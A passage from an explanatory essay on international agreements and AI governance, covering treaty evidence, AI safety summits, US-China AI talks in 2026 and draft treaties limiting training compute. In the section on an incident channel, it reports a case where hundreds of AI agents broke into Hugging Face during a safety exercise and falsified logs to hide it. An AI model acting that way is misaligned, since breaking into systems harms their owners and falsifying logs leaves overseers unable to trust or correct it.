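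These studies rely on informed guesses about what would have happened without the agreement, and people who have spent years studying an agreement may overrate its importance. Breitmeier and colleagues also note that people usually imagine things going badly without an agreement, which makes its achievements look larger. Hoffman's review may instead underrate agreements, because it can include only effects that someone has measured. The two kinds of evidence are compatible if many agreements help somewhat but few help enough.

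### Treaties that only lower a probability

Averages are a poor guide to treaties against existential risks, partly because few such treaties exist. Hoffman's team included only treaties with more than two parties, so it left out every arms agreement between Washington and Moscow alone. Enforcement also works differently for many of the treaties it did include, such as those on human rights. When a government mistreats its own citizens, other governments lose little, so they have little reason to respond. They would have far more reason to respond to a secret weapons programme, but also more to fear from a confrontation.

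A more basic difficulty is that the benefit may be invisible. Suppose a treaty halves the annual risk of human extinction from 1 to 0.5 per cent. With eight billion people alive, it saves 40 million lives a year on average. But the chance of surviving 50 years is 61 per cent without the treaty and 78 per cent with it, so humanity would probably survive either way. Someone who initially gave the treaty a 50 per cent chance of working, and otherwise thought it useless, should raise that only to 56 per cent after 50 years without extinction. A researcher would need about 4,700 years with the treaty and another 4,700 without it to have a good chance of detecting the effect statistically. Because a useless treaty would leave much the same record, the lack of evidence should not count for or against such a treaty.

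Researchers can instead study intermediate results that are observable and vary between countries, such as whether a state builds nuclear weapons or admits inspectors. But selection is again a problem, because many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not want nuclear weapons anyway.

### What the successful agreements had in common

Hoffman and John-Arne Røttingen, who also worked on the review, proposed in 2015 that treaties with social aims need incentives that match their members' interests, institutions that promote compliance or penalise violations, and well-resourced groups that campaign for them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* uses these conditions to explain why the WHO's code on recruiting foreign health workers had changed so little. Four years after the code was adopted, most of the officials and other informants interviewed in four rich countries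 said it had not led to any significant change in policy.

The ozone treaty met all these conditions. Countries gained from joining and lost trade by staying out, and some large producers supported the treaty once they expected a ban. Exporters have a similar reason to lobby for trade agreements. Good information is also a common feature of successful cooperation. In both environmental studies, agreements that improved knowledge of the problem tended to change behaviour more, and the ozone and smallpox efforts relied on regular measurement. Enforcement is a less consistent feature, since the smallpox campaign had no penalties for countries that fell behind.

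Theory, the ozone treaty and the trade results together make a fairly strong case that incentives matter, but the case for adding an enforcement clause to any given treaty is weaker. States may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, which would make the clauses look more effective than they are. Or, as Downs's theory implies, states may insist on penalties where cheating is most tempting, which would make the clauses look less effective than they are.

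A penalty clause can also deter states from joining. Suppose 100 countries would join a treaty without penalties and each cut its emissions by 2 units, for a total of 200. With penalties, each member would cut 8 units, so the total would rise to 240 if 30 countries joined but fall to 160 if only 20 did. Adding up each member's contribution would be the wrong test for a danger that one country could unleash alone, because losing a single state with dangerous laboratories might outweigh everything the clause gained. Penalties would also have to apply well before the disaster, for instance when a government turns inspectors away, because nobody could impose them afterwards.

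## Attempts to agree on limits for AI

Governments have negotiated over nuclear weapons since 1946 and over climate change since the early 1990s. Their first meeting on the dangers of the most advanced AI was in 2023, and no treaty yet limits how powerful a system anyone may build. AI is the only one of Harari's three threats whose basic rules are not yet settled. The negotiations are also unusual because private companies build the technology, and some of their leaders say it could destroy humanity.

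### The paradox of trust

In *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, a talk in Beijing in March 2025, Harari said he asks the people who lead AI development why they move so fast despite the risks. Almost all reply that they would rather be careful, but that if they slowed down, a more ruthless competitor would win and dominate the world. He then asks whether they could trust the superintelligent AI they are building, meaning AI much smarter than humans, and the same people say they could. Harari thinks they have this backwards, because people have thousands of years of experience with human motives and with ways of keeping power in check, but almost none with AI, which can change in ways its designers did not foresee.

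The developers' two answers do not strictly contradict each other, because a company can test and retrain its own system but not a rival company. Harari would reply that a machine that can learn may change after the tests. His account relies on private conversations, though, and executives have an obvious reason to describe a race for profit as a duty to keep worse people from winning.

Even so, an invented example shows how a sincere developer could reason this way. Suppose it is racing one rival, and each is equally likely to finish first. It thinks its own system has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 20 per cent chance, so the overall risk is 17.5 per cent. Slowing down would cut the risk from its own system to 5 per cent, but would also cut its chance of finishing first to 10 per cent. The overall risk would rise to 18.5 per cent, so it keeps racing.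 If both slowed down and each cut its risk by 10 percentage points, the overall risk would be 7.5 per cent.

This result depends on the developer believing that its rival's system is more dangerous than its own. If it put the risk from each system at 15 per cent, slowing down unilaterally would reduce the overall risk from 15 to 14 per cent. Distrust can therefore keep a race going even among people whose only aim is to prevent a catastrophe.

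Harari proposes that humans build more trust in each other before anyone builds superintelligent AI. The nuclear record suggests that rivals need less trust than that to agree on limits. The superpowers did not trust each other in 1963, but they banned the nuclear tests that each could detect from a distance.

Harari was not hopeful about an agreement at the time. Keio University X Dignity Center's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* records him saying in Tokyo, eight days before the Beijing talk, that the possibility of a global agreement on AI risks had "evaporated" since the last US election. He also said it was not too late to build enough trust to bring AI under control. In October 2026 he again said it was not too late, according to udn's *歷史學家哈拉瑞：明知風險卻無人放慢腳步 AI競賽已近瘋狂* (2026), a Taiwanese report of a talk he gave by video. By then he was encouraged that AI had become an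 important political issue for the first time, and that voters were asking candidates in the American midterm elections what they would do about it.

Harari called the AI race close to madness because, in his view, everyone knows that speed is dangerous and nobody dares to slow down first. He wanted people to assume that every system will contain errors and to develop AI gradually enough to find them. He thought AI could improve medicine and transport and did not want to stop it.

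### Summits and the United Nations

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three more summits followed.

| Summit | Who supported the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Did not sign | Signed |
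| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Signed | Signed |

The Bletchley declaration warned that the most capable systems could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. The Paris statement focused more on access and sustainability, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

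By the New Delhi summit, the United States and China were both signing again, but none of these texts is binding. The declaration with the most signatories does not limit what any government can build. These texts fit the argument of Downs and colleagues that states readily accept agreements that require little of them.

The United Nations has created two bodies on AI, neither of which can make rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Regular scientific assessments helped governments tighten the ozone treaty, so the panel could be useful. But it will be less persuasive if the United States,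 which has the most advanced AI, rejects it.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Meanwhile, the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, have begun to talk directly. After Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump in Washington, the White House announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese one the "AI Dialogue". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, so the American title doesn't mean that the talks are about superintelligence in Harari's sense. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the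 governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

An incident channel would work like the hotline of 1963. Suppose an autonomous program built by an American company breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese officials may be unable to tell whether it was an accident or an attack, and a quick message could stop them from retaliating. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report of a similar case, in which nearly 700 agents (programs that act on their own) built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs.

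Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology, told VOA that such a channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. They would also have to protect sensitive information, since a frank report might reveal what a system can do. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

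The next exchange was due by November. On 10 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met on 19 November and discussed AI, which meets the deadline if their talks count as the exchange. Press accounts of the summit mention no separate session of the dialogue and no agreed testing methods.

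The clearest result came the next day, when Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump then announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their contents or of when the two countries would negotiate them.

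The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, points out that the American government has not explained how much human involvement is enough. A commander might only have to approve a whole operation once, or might have to confirm every strike. The Chinese foreign ministry's account promises to keep AI under human control but names no limits on military systems. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader than that agreement if China shares Bessent's reading of it.

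Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the promise. Monitoring it would be very hard, because a state could keep a person in the process but leave the real decision to the machine, and a foreign government would have no way to know. Harari said in Tokyo that armies already use AI to choose targets, and that by one account a human analyst takes no more than 30 seconds to check each choice.

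Trump's position is also unclear. On the day he met Xi, he told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. But he told Fox News that he and Xi both want moderate rules for safety. That same day, an American rule took effect to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in data centres in other countries. Guo Shan, an economist who follows China, told CNA that safety talks had probably become less likely, because officials in Beijing see infighting in Washington and do not know whom to talk to.

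### Calls to slow down, and the replies

Some of the pressure for restraint in 2026 came from inside the AI industry. Employees called for it in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to accepting outside evaluators. Sam Altman, head of its rival OpenAI, agreed that companies should pace themselves and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

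One would expect this order of commitments in a collective action problem. A company can admit evaluators without falling far behind, but it falls further behind if it slows down alone. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports that he made a similar promise a few days later.

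Bessent justified this policy by saying that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said people were already using in cyberattacks. A lead could also allow more caution, since a country seven months ahead could use several of those months for extra tests and still finish first. But its companies would have to use the time that way while competing with one another. The argument also gives China no reason to accept second place, and a lead does not protect against a catastrophe caused by the leader's own system.

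Others think the danger is overstated. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They expect people to remain in control by ordinary means, such as audits and limits on what a system may do. They also argue that restricting AI to a few approved developers would be hard to enforce, concentrate power and leave society less able to withstand misuse. If they are right, a strict treaty would give up large benefits to prevent something unlikely. Their case is strongest on how slowly businesses and hospitals change, and weaker on incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, where a few hundred programs did harm without being widely adopted.

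### Two designs for a treaty

The most detailed plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues think the danger is extreme. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

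During training, computer chips adjust a model until it performs well. The draft limits the total number of calculations in a training run because larger runs usually produce more capable models.

| Calculations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Coalition must approve and monitor |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |

The ban would cover training runs smaller than some that developers have already completed. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train. People could keep using existing models.

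Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a facility monitored by inspectors. If each chip performs 10^15 useful calculations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the banned level but only about a week to reach 10^22 calculations. The rule would therefore make a secret training run above the banned level slow and awkward, but would do much less to stop small unapproved runs.

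Better methods can also produce a more capable model from the same number of calculations. If the calculations needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a training run at the limit in three years would match one 27 times as large today. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research that leads towards superintelligence as well, and monitor it partly through interviews and whistleblowers. This is the hardest part to enforce, because developing new ideas doesn't require a factory and inspectors can't count them.

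Much of the draft resembles earlier arms control. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, it provides for challenge inspections, in which one state can demand a visit to a site in another. It lets the United States and China gather their own intelligence on each other, much as SALT I relied on each side's satellites. Its controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment resemble those on nuclear technology. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would let the coalition disrupt a dangerous project in a country that had never signed if sanctions failed, which that country might regard as an act of war.

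Scher and colleagues concede that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, and that the political will for the ban they propose does not exist. Their plan would give up useful AI and America's lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create some openings for authoritarian control. They estimate that if America paused alone, it might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both America and China might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. They therefore want nearly every country to join, and they propose reaching the full agreement in stages.

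Any such treaty would also need a way to loosen its limits, and Finke found little precedent for this. His July 2026 paper considers several solutions. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the time preparing to develop AI rapidly afterwards. A council of scientists could decide when AI is safe enough, but governments might disagree with it and resent losing control. He recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development.

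States could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, as they can from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke admits that this model has caused trouble, since the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate. He judges conditions by four criteria and ranks precedent last, after how accurately a condition tracks the danger, how much sovereignty it preserves and how easily parties can verify it.

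Finke suggests that a state should give four months' notice before leaving an agreement, because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about that long. With notice that short, signatories could still respond if an outsider began to catch up. But about seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study required longer notice. Four months' notice would also let a state that had prepared in secret leave soon after its rivals learned of its plans. A longer period would protect members from each other but expose them to outsiders, so the right length depends on which they fear more.

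### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Finke assumes that governments entering such an agreement would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He relies partly on a 2023 statement in which hundreds of AI researchers and executives compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But only governments can sign treaties, and Trump's remarks suggest that his is far from sharing that fear.

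The bombing of Hiroshima showed what an atomic bomb could do, but researchers still disagree about whether AI could cause extinction. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed humans at every task, so most put the chance lower. As in the treaty models, a government that doubts the danger has little reason to accept limits.

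AI is also much more useful than nuclear weapons. Harari said in Tokyo that nuclear war has no advantages, but that AI's enormous promise makes its dangers harder to understand. AI companies have customers, investors and lobbyists who would all lose from strict limits, whereas no company sells hydrogen bombs to the public. The closest nuclear parallel is civilian power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with reactors to states that renounced nuclear weapons, and a treaty on AI could likewise offer access to approved systems. Inspectors would then face the problem that troubled Baruch's advisers, since the same chips can run a safe model or train a dangerous one.

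An AI treaty would need relatively few parties at first, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. The number needed could grow quickly, because a trained model is a computer file and, unlike a warhead, anyone who steals it can copy it without limit.

Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on missiles, but may be easier to verify than limits on biological weapons. The largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and only a few companies can make the chips. That advantage may not last. Bessent says that China is buying few of the chips it is allowed to import because it is trying to build its own supply chain, though he thinks it is many years behind. If it succeeds, inspectors will have to track another country's factories. American export controls are meant to help the US win the AI race, but they could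 make it harder to end the race by agreement because they give China another reason to make its own chips.

In one respect AI gives rivals a better reason to cooperate than nuclear weapons did. An AI system that escaped control could destroy the country that built it even if no enemy attacked, so a government convinced of the danger would have little reason to cheat on a ban. But a government that expects to control its own system will see AI as a weapon that its rival must not get first. The two governments may therefore need to agree about the danger before they can agree on limits. Honest reports of accidents through the new channel could help persuade both.
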